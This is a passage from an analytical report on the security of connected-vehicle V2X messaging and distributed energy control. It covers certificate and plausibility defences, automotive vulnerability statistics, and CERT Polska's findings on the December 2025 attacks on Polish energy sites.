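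Object sharing is mostly at the demonstration stage. 森脇 (2026), in *アウディやVWが参画、次世代コネクテッドカー技術の実証実験…V2X料金収受に成功*, describes a February 2026 event in California where companies showed roadside sensors that detect road users, including vehicles without radios, and report them to connected cars. The industry association's own account, 5GAA's *C-V2X continues to drive the automotive transformation*, reports a first road demonstration in which two vehicles shared sensor data and triggered a warning about a pedestrian. In another demonstration planned for the California event, Kapsch TrafficCom expected a self-driving Valeo car to use radio messages to brake for a test dummy entering the road from a blind corner. A false object report could make such a car brake without a driver's decision.

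None of these companies describes cars that exchange feature maps, so SOMBRA, PosePert and the other attacks on intermediate fusion don't apply to their systems. Some of them could still be attacked with false positions or false objects in late fusion.

The small number of equipped cars also weakens defences that compare data from collaborators. Suppose an insider is near a car that has 19 other cars within radio range. If 4% of cars have the radio, the chance that at least one of the 19 has it and could act as a witness is 1 − 0.96¹⁹, or 54%. At 25%, the chance is more than 99%. The witness must also be honest and able to see the disputed spot. The 4% figure for China probably refers to new cars, so the share on the road would be lower.

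### What each safeguard can catch

Certificates are the main protection for connected vehicles. North America's credential system gives each enrolled car short-lived certificates under changing pseudonyms, so that an observer can't easily track a car by its messages. Receivers reject messages from senders without a valid certificate and use timestamps to detect most replayed messages. These measures don't stop an insider with a valid certificate from sending false messages.

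The privacy design can help an insider. If several of a car's certificates are valid at the same time, a compromised car can use them in parallel to appear as several vehicles, which is called a Sybil attack. This undermines any defence that counts votes, because an insider with five usable certificates could outvote three honest cars without an accomplice. Medam says that certificate checks alone cannot detect this and that receivers would need to recognise features of the radio signal itself. He cites experiments showing that the attack is feasible on real vehicle radio channels, but they are not evidence that anyone has used it in traffic.

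Plausibility checks test the content of messages. If a vehicle reports two positions 10 metres apart within a tenth of a second, the implied speed is at least 360 kilometres an hour, so software can reject the messages. It can also reject physically impossible accelerations, like some of those in Kalogiannis's platoon simulations. But false values that are consistent with one another, like the constant position offset described earlier, pass these checks.

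Comparing messages with the receiver's own radar or laser scanner is stronger, at least where those sensors have a view. Medam writes that no existing intrusion detection system for V2X messages makes this comparison. That is a fairer description of systems that examine only the message stream, but it is too broad if it includes research on shared perception, where CAD compares detections with what several vehicles' scanners recorded.

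Rejecting a suspicious message can also be dangerous, because it may be a genuine emergency alert. Medam proposes that the car take up to 10 milliseconds to classify each message as accept, drop, quarantine or escalate. Escalated messages go to a roadside unit, which has another 50 milliseconds to compare reports from several vehicles. A car moving at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 80 centimetres in those 60 milliseconds. However, the proposal works only near a roadside unit, and Medam tested neither its accuracy nor its speed.

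Misbehaviour reporting works over a longer period. A car that detects suspicious messages can send them as evidence to a central authority, which decides whether to exclude the sender. ETSI has standardised a format for such reports. The authority has to guard against false accusations. An attacker could report an honest car, or use a physical object, as in TrustFlip, to make honest cars report one another. Requiring reports from several vehicles helps, unless one attacker is posing as all of them.

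Revocation then removes the sender's credentials. In the North American design, the authority can publish a list that lets receivers recognise an excluded car's remaining certificates. The European design relies mainly on refusing new certificates, so a car can keep sending until its current ones expire. Neither method can stop the first attack, because one such as PosePert can take only a few frames, while an authority needs far longer to collect reports and distribute a decision. Revocation can stop an insider from repeating the attack, which matters most if replacing the credentials is expensive.

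### Where reported car software flaws lie

An attacker who does not own a suitable car could become an insider by taking over someone else's. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg and Chalmers University of Technology studied 413 automotive software vulnerabilities reported between January 2022 and September 2024. The shares in the table come from TSN's *Не лише двигун і гальма*, and the numbers are calculated from those shares. The last column is a judgement about how control of such software could affect shared data, not a finding of the study.

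| Software with the flaw | Share | Approximate number | Possible effect on shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| External apps, websites and cloud services | 36.2% | 150 | Usually indirect, through remote commands to the car |
| On-board processors and embedded software | 23.5% | 97 | Could alter sensor data before the car signs them |
| Telematics, which sends and receives vehicle data | 14.8% | 61 | Could alter messages if the unit also handles V2X |
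| Simulation software | 8.0% | 33 | Affects development, not cars on the road |

Telematics flaws are relevant because manufacturers have begun to combine mobile data and V2X in one unit. MarketsandMarkets reports that LG is mass-producing such a unit for a European carmaker. A flaw in such a unit could let a remote attacker act as an insider in many cars at once, more cars than most defences assume.

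Market Business News' *Connected-car security risks increasingly sit in apps and cloud services* reports that the share of flaws in apps, websites and cloud services has nearly tripled since earlier research. The researchers also found 827 vulnerable software libraries in 20 automotive-related code repositories. Several products can use the same library, so one flaw can reach cars from different makers, but a vulnerable library in a repository does not mean that a car contains an exploitable copy. New Atlas' *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers* reports that about 45% of the 413 flaws were rated high severity and another 16% were critical, compared with 5% in an earlier study.

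These figures count weaknesses rather than attacks. Sözcü's *Sürücülerin her gün farkında olmadan kullandığı özellik* reports that only 17 automotive flaws from the period were in the US cybersecurity agency's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The categories above also do not separate V2X messaging from other functions, so they do not show how many flaws would let an attacker send false messages.

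In a 2015 demonstration, security researchers gained remote access to a Jeep Cherokee through its entertainment system and interfered with its steering, brakes and accelerator. Fiat Chrysler then recalled about 1.4 million vehicles in the United States for a software update. The researchers did not use the car to send false data to other vehicles. An attacker with that much control would have little need for false shared data to harm the car's occupants, but might use it to harm people in other cars.

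### The attacks in Poland on 29 December 2025

On 29 December 2025, an attacker damaged control and communication equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland. The farms kept generating electricity, but the companies that run the local grids lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team.

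The attacker also tried to destroy data at a large heat and power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, but security software blocked the attack. CERT Polska concluded that the attacker could have used the access to the farms to disrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have made the national grid unstable at that time.

At a second, smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, the attacker halted the controllers that ran its processes. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, the operators responded quickly and customers lost neither heat nor power.

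On 15 January, the Polish government said in *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (2026) that there was "no blackout or other negative consequences". The statement mentioned two heat and power plants, but CERT Polska's first report, two weeks later, covered only one. The August report confirms that there was no blackout, but a turbine did stop briefly, which is a negative consequence.

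The Polish attacks sabotaged controllers and communications. The attacker corrupted or erased the software of some devices and put others into a stopped state, whereas in the false data attacks described earlier, the controllers keep working but follow the wrong target. The Polish attacks are evidence that a capable attacker will target distributed energy equipment and can reach it, but not of how well observers, filters or trust weights would work.

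They also do not show what happens when a microgrid loses its communications network. The farms could keep running without instructions because other generators on the national grid held the frequency. An islanded microgrid has no such support and would have to rely on droop control alone.

### Who carried out the attacks

Attributions of the attack agree on Russia but differ on which organisation was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. It found some similarities between the destructive software and tools associated with another group, Sandworm, but too few to attribute the software to it. CERT Polska could not determine whether Sandworm took part.

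Some security companies gave the software more weight. Particle.news' *Poland Blames FSB-Linked Hackers for December Cyberattacks on Energy and Industry* contrasts CERT Polska's conclusion with private analyses that point to Sandworm, and names ESET and Dragos. Computer Weekly's *Russia’s cyber attacks on Polish utilities draws NCSC alert* attributes the attacks to units of both the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and the GRU, its military intelligence service. Infrastructure and software are different kinds of evidence, and groups can share or copy either.

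In July 2026, the United Kingdom and EU member states formally attributed the attack to the FSB's Centre 16, which supports CERT Polska's reading. The UK government's announcement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, adds that the attack could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. It doesn't explain this figure, which is hard to reconcile with CERT Polska's analysis. The large plant supplied *heat* to nearly half a million customers, and losing the wind and solar farms would not have destabilised the grid.

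### Lessons and guidance for distributed energy

Maintenance was under way at the smaller plant, so staff first thought a contractor's engineers had caused the shutdown and reported it for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. It now recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents.

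The operators reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. They began this work while the attacker was still in the network. Operators of a plant that supplies heat in winter can't always wait for investigators, so they need to store logs somewhere other than on the device.

The route into the smaller plant is the closest parallel to the insider problem in cooperative control. The attacker entered through a private mobile network that a grid operator used to communicate with energy sites. Devices on this network could connect to one another, so one compromised site gave access to another owner's plant. CERT Polska surveyed users of such networks and found this configuration common in Poland. It advises operators to isolate the devices from each other, trust the private network no more than the internet unless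 they can verify its security, and permit only the connections a site needs.

Many of the damaged controllers came from a manufacturer that offered digital signature checks on new software, but none of the affected devices that supported the checks had them enabled. Even if they had been enabled, an attacker could have bypassed them through a known flaw. Unchanged default passwords and remote logins without a second factor made the attacks easier.

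General guidance for distributed energy covers many of the same topics. IEEE 1547.3, published in 2023, is a cybersecurity guide for generators and batteries that connect to local grids. Owners must follow it only if a regulator, grid operator or contract requires it. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reports that in January 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies issued principles for connecting industrial equipment, which include preparing a plan to isolate it. After the July attribution, the agencies gave more specific advice, which included replacing old versions of a network management protocol and disabling a remote installation feature on Cisco devices, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026). Poland's government also announced further safeguards,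 including a new law on the national cybersecurity system.

Most of this advice aims to keep intruders out and limit how far they can move, so it does less against a false set-point from a legitimate device. CERT Polska recommends watching for traffic that departs from a connection's normal pattern, which would probably reveal a network scan. But if a battery normally receives power commands between 0 and 5 megawatts, a false command of 4 megawatts is within that range and has the same format and sender as a true one. To catch it, the operator has to compare the command with the state of the grid, as Liu and colleagues do when they calculate a neighbour's voltage from the current on the connecting line.

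### What incident records miss

The Polish turbine stopped visibly, on a day when the authorities were already investigating similar attacks, but its operators still blamed a contractor at first. A false set-point would be easier to overlook. If a false correction made one inverter carry more than its share of the load, an engineer would probably suspect poor tuning or a faulty sensor. A car that brakes for a false object appears to have an unreliable detector. An investigator could distinguish an attack from a detector fault only if the car had stored the messages it received.

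A record with no incidents is little evidence of the true incident rate without an estimate of the share of incidents that investigators recognise. Suppose two million connected cars run for a year without a recorded case of harm from false messages. If investigators recognise every case, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per million cars a year, because a higher rate would have had a more than 95% chance of producing at least one case. If they recognise only one case in a hundred, the limit rises to 150 per million.

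Vulnerability databases have a similar gap, since they contain only the flaws that somebody found and disclosed. Hacking competitions are another source, and their participants have to make an attack work. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (2026) classifies flaws from such competitions by threat and risk. However, competitors choose their targets, so how often a flaw appears in competitions doesn't show how often criminals use it.

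Incident records cannot cover systems that are not yet in use. Cars do not yet exchange feature maps, and the farms in Poland took instructions from grid operators instead of agreeing on set-points with one another. Accident statistics from cars that only warn their drivers will also be a poor guide to the risks of cars that brake on a radio message, because a driver who sees an empty road can ignore a false warning.
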